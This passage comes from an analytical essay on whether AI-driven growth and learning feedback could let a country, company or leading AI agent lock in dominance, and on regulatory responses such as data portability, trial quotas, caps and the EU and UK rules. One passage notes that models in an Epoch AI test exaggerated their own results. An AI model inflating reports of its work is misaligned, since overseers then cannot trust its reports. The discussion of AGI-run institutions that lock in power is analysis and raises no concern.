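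Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover. Japan and South Korea came close to US output per person this way, though India remains far behind, so copying takes more than access to the technology. AI companies would also want to sell to foreign customers. If American AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, the robots and much of the know-how would be in Germany.

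To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the others, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely way this would happen is that a group of allies would extend today's limits on chip exports to authoritarian countries. But smugglers get around such limits, and trade data suggest they moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

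A reader of the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies in a comment that if research were automated, few people would know the secrets, so few could leak them. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years could outgrow the rest if nobody attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. This is a good point about methods that never leave a data centre, but it applies much less to products, because a buyer can take a robot apart or train a model on another model's answers.

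Allies might also hesitate to join a group that outgrows the rest, because some members could later leave the others behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold such a group together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from splitting off.

### Could a company do it?

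A company would start from a much smaller share of the world's physical capital. Davidson imagines one that briefly has a monopoly on the best AI and owns $1 trillion of machines and factories, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If its capital doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period soon after AGI, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. It would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else grew.

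Davidson calls outgrowing the rest unlikely but plausible, and later wrote that faster doubling seemed more plausible to him than before. A company can coordinate more easily than a country and could refuse sales that help its rivals. But a government would have to let it build more industry than any state has.

### What rivals might do

Forethought's analysis deliberately leaves out military action, which may be its largest omission. A country that expects to become powerless in two years has a strong reason to act while it still can. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's AI project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres rather than let the rival gain such an advantage. They called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

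This works only if rivals can see what is happening in time. METR's staff had access to internal data and interviews at Anthropic and were still unsure whether progress there was 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. A foreign government would know less. It might attack a project that was no threat, or wait until the leader could defend itself.

### Why such an order might last

A leader that stops improving will eventually lose a purely technological lead, because followers will reach the same limits. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources, it would keep them even after others matched its technology. That would meet the test for lock-in, since the advantage would outlast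 its cause. It isn't clear that a country with 60 percent of world output could claim more than 60 percent of these resources, so the race for space might only preserve existing dominance.

An order also needs people or machines to uphold it. Dictators die, successors change course, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes of change. A regime could store an exact digital description of its goals, use AI systems that share those goals as officials and police, and check later copies against the originals. Finnveden and his coauthors think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

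Copying is important to this argument because a majority vote among copies can correct errors. If each stored copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the chance that most of three copies are wrong is about 0.03 percent. With nine copies, it is about one in 80 million.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues more broadly that early choices could have effects that never fade, even without a single ruler. Several powers that divided up space, for instance, might keep their shares forever. Institutions run by AGI could contribute to this, as could people who live indefinitely and so never hand over power, and people who choose the values of the beings that come after them. Technology might also eventually stop producing surprises that upset the existing order, and defence might become easier than attack.

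These arguments show what might become possible, but nobody has any experience of institutions run by AGI. They also depend on AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. The models in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their own results, which is a reason not to trust such models to guard a constitution. Extra copies protect against damage only if they fail independently, and officials that are all copies of one model would share any hidden flaw and vote for the same mistake.

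## When and how to intervene

Anyone who might act against agent A must choose between acting before they know whether its lead is harmful and waiting until the lead is much harder to reverse. Measures that do little damage if they prove unnecessary, such as letting clients take an agent's notes to a rival, are worth adopting early. Limits on how much work the best agent may do need stronger evidence. German and EU law already allow some action before a firm dominates its market, but neither clearly covers an agent that leads only because it has learned more.

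### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change its course but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that groups with an interest in keeping the technology have by then formed around it. On the job platform, these groups would include every client that has connected A to its accounting system.

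How long it makes sense to wait depends on how fast the reversal cost grows. Let C be the cost of reversing A's lead today, m the factor by which that cost grows during the wait, and p the chance that the lead is harmful and won't fade by itself. Let H be the harm done by acting against a lead that was harmless. Acting now costs C, plus H if it was a mistake. Waiting costs m·C if the lead turns out to be harmful, and nothing otherwise. Waiting is cheaper on average when

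p < (C + H) / (m·C + H)

If the reversal cost doubles every year, m is 2 after one year and 32 after five. The table shows how likely a harmful lead can be before waiting costs more than intervening now.

| Harm from a mistaken intervention | One-year wait | Five-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| Equal to today's reversal cost | 67% | 6% |
| Ten times today's reversal cost | 92% | 26% |

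A year of study is often worth the delay. A five-year procedure makes sense only if the lead is probably harmless, and even then mostly when a mistake would do a lot of damage. The formula also overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that waiting will reveal whether the lead is harmful, that A does no harm in the meantime, and that someone will still be able to intervene at the end, when it is harder.

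Collingridge doubted that anyone could reliably foresee a technology's effects, so he recommended choices that are easy to correct later, such as keeping several technical options alive and preferring many small units to a few large ones. For agents, that could mean requiring exportable notes before anyone has a lead. If this requirement lengthened the doubling time of the reversal cost from one year to two, a five-year delay would multiply the cost by 5.7 instead of 32.

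### The case for caution

The American judge Frank Easterbrook made the classic argument for restraint in a 1984 article, "The Limits of Antitrust". Courts will sometimes wrongly ban useful practices and sometimes wrongly tolerate monopolies, but he thought the harm from a wrongful ban lasts longer. Other firms also avoid the banned practice, so the loss continues, whereas a monopoly's high prices attract competitors who eventually bring them down.

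The second half of this argument is weaker for agents that learn. High prices attract newcomers, but newcomers have to make up for the experience they lack, and that gap may be growing. Easterbrook's reasoning works well when feedback is weak (g below 1), since the shares of equally good agents then even out anyway, but it works badly when g is well above 1.

Many leads disappear without intervention. MySpace lost its position to Facebook, and OpenAI lost first place in business spending on AI models, and no regulator forced either change. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), argues that if the big technology companies could simply have extended their dominance into AI, OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have risen as they did. It also argues that network effects are weaker for AI models than for platforms, and that early rules could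 discourage developers from experimenting while the market is still taking shape. This is good evidence against assuming that today's giants will win, but weaker evidence that no company will, because the newcomers ICLE mentions could become entrenched themselves, as ICLE acknowledges.

Regulators can also mistake a challenger for an incumbent. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes standing rules on very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, objected when the European Commission designated it a gatekeeper. *Incumbent or Challenger?* (van den Boom, 2024) explains that ByteDance called itself a challenger because it had far fewer additional products than the other gatekeepers. The EU's General Court rejected its case in 2024. Yet competition from TikTok helped persuade a US judge in 2025 that the government had not proven Meta held a monopoly. Both decisions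 could be right under their own laws, but a rule that slowed TikTok down might have protected Meta.

### Sharing what the leader has learned

Portable memory lets a client give B the notes A made about the client's work, so the client does not have to teach its date format to B. Data sharing goes further and requires A's owner to give rivals the lessons that help with every client. B would need data sharing to learn, for example, that it should split large files first.

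The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), its first review of the DMA, reports that more than 40 companies, most of them small or medium-sized, have built portability tools into their services. Users can authorise these companies to fetch their social media posts, shopping records or search history. This shows that firms will use such data if they can get it, but not that any leader lost customers as a result. The Commission also enforces the law it is assessing.

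For agents, the form of the exported memory may matter more than the right to export it. Agents in the tests by Zhao and colleagues relied far more on raw records than on condensed lessons, so a rule that gave B only A's condensed lessons might achieve little. But raw records contain clients' files, prices and complaints. A client can agree to move its own records, but sharing all clients' records with a competitor would require either every client's consent or anonymisation, which removes some useful detail.

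Sharing also makes learning less profitable for A's owner, who paid for the early mistakes. Delaying the sharing would protect some of that profit. If experience loses 1 percent of its value each week, lessons that B receives after six months are worth 77 percent of what they were. If it loses 10 percent a week, they are worth only 6 percent, and the rule is nearly useless. So a regulator has to know how quickly experience goes out of date before choosing the delay.

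### Giving rivals a trial

A platform can weaken the link between past success and new work by assigning some jobs at random, or by reserving a quota of them for newcomers. Suppose it assigns a fraction e of jobs at random to A or B and lets clients choose for the rest. Near an even split, A's lead in new jobs is then g·(1 − e) times its lead in past jobs, so the lead shrinks whenever

e > 1 − 1/g

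That is 9 percent of jobs when g = 1.1, 33 percent when g = 1.5 and 50 percent when g = 2. A smaller quota keeps B supplied with some jobs but doesn't let it catch up. With g = 2 and a tenth of jobs assigned at random, a dominant A would settle at about 95 percent of jobs.

Assigning jobs at random gives some clients a worse agent. Suppose agent A's work is worth $100 a job, agent B's is worth $90, and A would otherwise win every job. Assigning 10 percent of jobs at random between them would cost clients an average of 50 cents per job, and assigning half at random would cost $2.50. Clients may also resent random assignment, so the platform would probably have to offer them a discount.

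The best evidence that trials work comes from the Bing experiment, which studied people rather than agents. Google users who had been paid to try Bing for two weeks were far more likely to keep it than those who had only been required to choose a search engine. A choice screen, which asks users to pick a provider from a list, is a much weaker measure because it gives them no experience of the alternatives. The model based on the Bing experiment predicted that a screen would barely lower Google's share. The Commission says that smaller browsers have reported a surge in use since the DMA introduced such screens, but it gives no market shares.

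In September 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) revised its plan for choice screens. According to Business Quarter's *CMA widens Google search choice proposals* (2026), people would choose a search service when they first use an Android phone or open Chrome, and the list could include AI assistants. EconoTimes' *Google Challenges UK Plan to Include AI Assistants on Search Choice Screens* (2026) reports that Google objects and that OpenAI wants wider eligibility. The search company DuckDuckGo complains that the method for allocating places could favour large AI apps. If it does, that is a serious problem, because giving places to popular apps would make them more popular and strengthen the feedback loop that the screen is meant to weaken.

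### Limiting what a lead can buy

Of the measures here, a capacity limit is the most certain to prevent dominance, because it stops A from using its earnings and reputation to win an ever larger share of the work.

A cap is also the most expensive option if A really is better. If A's work is worth $100 and everyone else's is worth $90, Chiu and colleagues' cap of three jobs in sixteen would cost clients about $8 a job compared with letting A do everything. An agent that has reached its limit also has less reason to improve, though it could still raise its prices. The cap has to apply to owners, not to single copies of an agent.

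A milder intervention is to rate agents separately for each type of task. A good record with spreadsheets then gives A no head start in translation, and inequality was much lower in simulations by Chiu and colleagues when there were more types of job. But separate ratings are less reliable, so clients would find it harder to spot good agents, including good newcomers. If a platform splits the same jobs evenly among 16 ratings instead of one, each rating rests on a sixteenth of the evidence and has four times the random error.

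When agents negotiate with each other, a leader can also profit from weaker opponents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions two proposed remedies: a baseline agent service for everyone, and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would protect weak agents from bad bargains but also shut them out of good deals with strong agents. According to the paper, there is probably no easy solution.

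### Making it easier to switch

Interoperability means rival products can work with the same systems. If agents A and B both connect to accounting software in a standard way, a client that leaves A doesn't have to spend weeks rebuilding the connection. A client can also use both agents at once, which lets it test B on a few jobs.

Early results in Europe are mixed. Under the DMA, other messaging services can now exchange messages with WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger, and the Commission reports that new providers have entered the market. But the Commission decided it was too early to extend the requirement to social networks, partly because a study found that the technology would be more complex and that few users or businesses wanted interoperability. Clients of AI agents may want it more, since rebuilding a connection costs them money.

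Standard connections give attackers more ways in, and a standard is hard to change once everybody depends on it. Interoperability also doesn't transfer experience from A to B, so it lowers switching costs but doesn't narrow a gap in skill. Still, Gahntz lists it among the measures that would help in nearly all of his four scenarios for the AI market, along with cheaper switching between cloud providers, strategic public purchasing and conditions on public spending for AI. Such measures suit a regulator that can't yet tell which scenario it is in.

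### Laws that apply before dominance

Germany changed its competition act in January 2021 to stop platform markets from tipping, or moving irreversibly towards one firm. Section 20(3a) applies to firms with "superior market power" in markets with network effects or several groups of users. These firms may not hinder competitors from building their own network effects if this creates a serious risk to competition. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main developments in competition law and policy 2021 Germany* (2022) notes that the rule applies to firms below the usual threshold of dominance, and suggests that it may prove more "revolutionary" than a better-known rule, passed at the same time, for the largest platforms. Clifford Chance's *First application of the new German prohibition on platform market tipping* (2021) describes Section 20(3a) as probably the first rule of its kind in Europe.

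Hausfeld's *First practical experiences with the private enforcement of the German ‘tipping paragraph’* counts four known court decisions under this section by late February 2022, all in one dispute. Hausfeld, a law firm, represented the winner, the property website Immowelt. Its larger rival, ImmoScout, had offered estate agents a 10 percent discount if they listed 95 percent of their properties only on ImmoScout for the first seven days. Many homes in Berlin are gone within a week, so rival sites would have received mostly stale listings, lost visitors and then lost more estate agents.

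A Berlin court banned the discount in April 2021. ImmoScout then offered a version that covered 75 percent of properties for 14 days, which the court banned in December. Next, ImmoScout let estate agents switch the condition off, and the court banned that version in February 2022. The appeals court held that nobody has to prove that tipping has begun, because lawmakers had knowingly accepted some risk of banning harmless conduct. It did require a realistic danger of a self-reinforcing process, though one chamber of the lower court thought even this was unnecessary.

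The rule would stop A's owner from offering clients a discount for keeping their new jobs away from B. But it targets obstruction, and German lawmakers didn't regard tipping as unlawful in itself. If A leads simply because it has done more jobs and learned from them, the rule gives B no claim. It also doesn't entitle B to A's data or to a connection with A's systems.

The DMA goes further in one respect. A firm can become a gatekeeper if it has an entrenched position or if "it is foreseeable that it will enjoy such a position in the near future" (quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*). In the second case, the Commission may apply a shorter list of duties, also reproduced there, which includes data portability and interoperability but not choice screens or the sharing of search data. This design is sensible because the duties on this list mostly do little harm if the forecast is wrong.

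The Commission's 2026 review covers seven gatekeepers and 23 services and reports no use of this provision. The nearest case is Apple's iPadOS, which the Commission designated in April 2024 although it had too few users to meet the normal thresholds. *When the rubber hits the digital road* (LexBlog, 2025) explains that the Commission expected the number of users to rise soon, but based the designation on a position that was already "entrenched and durable". A firm whose entrenched position is only foreseeable must still have a significant impact on the EU market and be an important route to customers. A small job platform where A is pulling ahead would meet neither condition.

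### How the EU and UK treat AI agents

The DMA covers only the types of service on its list. ICLE points out that a company can't become a gatekeeper for an AI agent alone unless the agent counts as a listed service, such as a search engine, browser or virtual assistant. In April 2026 the Commission decided against amending the act but said it would examine whether some AI services are virtual assistants. The Open Markets Institute criticised this as "business as usual". In January the Commission had also opened proceedings to spell out how Google must give competing AI services access to Android and to search data.

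On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI had reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. The company must now assess risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers data. These duties aren't meant to help competitors, but the designation might make it easier to argue that ChatGPT is also a search engine under the DMA.

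In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can write tailored rules for a company with "strategic market status". Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* notes that the status requires revenue of £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, which excludes small early leaders. The CMA gave Google the status for search in October 2025. It included Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant because it was unsure how that market would develop, and it promised to keep the exclusion under review.

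The CMA has so far relied on consumer law to deal with personal agents. On 16 November 2026, it and three other regulators wrote to ministers about these agents. When Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK eight days later, the CMA said that the usual rules on clear information and fair terms apply. Those rules can stop an agent's owner from misleading clients, but they don't make the owner's lead easier to reverse. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets*, UK regulators are also considering whether strategic market status could apply to AI agents.

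### Standing rules or separate cases

A standing rule covers everyone in a category from the start, while a separate case establishes what one company did wrong. The table shows how much the reversal cost would grow during several procedures.

| Procedure | Time | Growth if cost doubles yearly | Growth if cost doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First German injunction, after the law took effect | Under 3 months | Up to 1.2 times | Up to 2 times |
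| DMA duties, after designation | 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| UK rule on Google's use of publishers' content, after designation | 8 months | 1.6 times | 6 times |
| A five-year case | 60 months | 32 times | About 1 million times |

The EU and UK figures leave out the investigations before designation. The UK date comes from the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a decision that took effect on 3 June. The Commission argues that achieving the DMA's results through separate competition cases would have taken far longer and cost more. That is plausible, but standing rules also need enforcement, and four of the seven non-compliance proceedings that the Commission had opened by April 2026 were still unfinished. ICLE adds that detailed rules become outdated quickly, whereas the broad standards of competition law can cover unforeseen practices.

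All of these procedures are slow compared with how quickly a platform run by AI agents can change. On Moltbook, 1 percent of accounts had nearly all the upvotes after 12 days, by one count. At that speed, only rules built into the platform could take effect in time, such as ratings that stop counting old jobs, limits per owner or a small quota of random assignments.

A rule that triggers intervention as soon as inequality rises would be a mistake. In the simulated town, inequality soon fell again by itself, so intervening in week two would have been unnecessary. It would be sensible to make measures that impose little burden permanent and reserve caps and forced data sharing for cases with specific evidence. Fast injunctions can deal with obstruction, as in the ImmoScout dispute.

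### What to measure

I would start by measuring the strength of feedback, g, because it determines whether a lead tends to grow or fade. A platform could take agents that have each done about 100 jobs, give a random half of them ten extra jobs, and compare how many jobs each group wins next. If ten percent more experience brings five percent more new jobs, g is about 0.5, and if it brings 15 percent more, g is about 1.5.

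This takes a large platform. Suppose agents win 100 jobs a quarter on average, with a standard deviation of 50. With 1,600 agents in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.8 jobs, which is just small enough to distinguish a g of 0.5 from a g of 1. Smaller platforms could pool their results or repeat the test.

The second measurement is the reversal cost. A platform that estimates it by offering discounts to a sample of clients should keep the sample secret, since A's owner could otherwise let those clients go cheaply to make the lead look fragile. If the cost doubles every d months and a procedure takes T months, a regulator should start no later than when the cost reaches

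budget / 2^(T/d)

If the cost of intervening doubles every year, a regulator with a $1 million budget that takes five years to act must start by the time the cost reaches $31,250. A regulator that takes eight months can wait until the cost reaches $630,000, more than four years later. Faster procedures therefore give regulators more time to find out whether they need to act.

A platform should also have judges rate the quality of the work without knowing which agent did it, and record how many clients use more than one agent. The thresholds below are my proposal and would need testing.

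| Measurement | Favours restraint | Favours action |
|---|---|---|
| New jobs won after 10 percent more experience | Less than 10 percent more | Clearly more than 10 percent more |
| Reversal cost | Stable, or growing no faster than the budget | Likely to pass the budget before a procedure could finish |
| Blind test of quality | Leader is clearly better | Leader is no better than its rivals |
| Clients that use several agents | Many | Few, and falling |
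| Better newcomers | Gain clients within months | Stay small despite better work |

The Gini coefficient and HHI aren't in the table because high concentration is compatible with every entry in both columns. Both measures are still useful for deciding where to look.

The readings will often conflict. If A is clearly better, but feedback is strong and A's lead is quickly becoming harder to reverse, portable notes and a small trial quota are better than a cap, which would penalize clients for A's success. If A is no better than B and clients stay only because leaving is hard, interoperability addresses the cause directly. A cap is justified only if feedback is strong, there is little time left to intervene, and the milder measures have failed.
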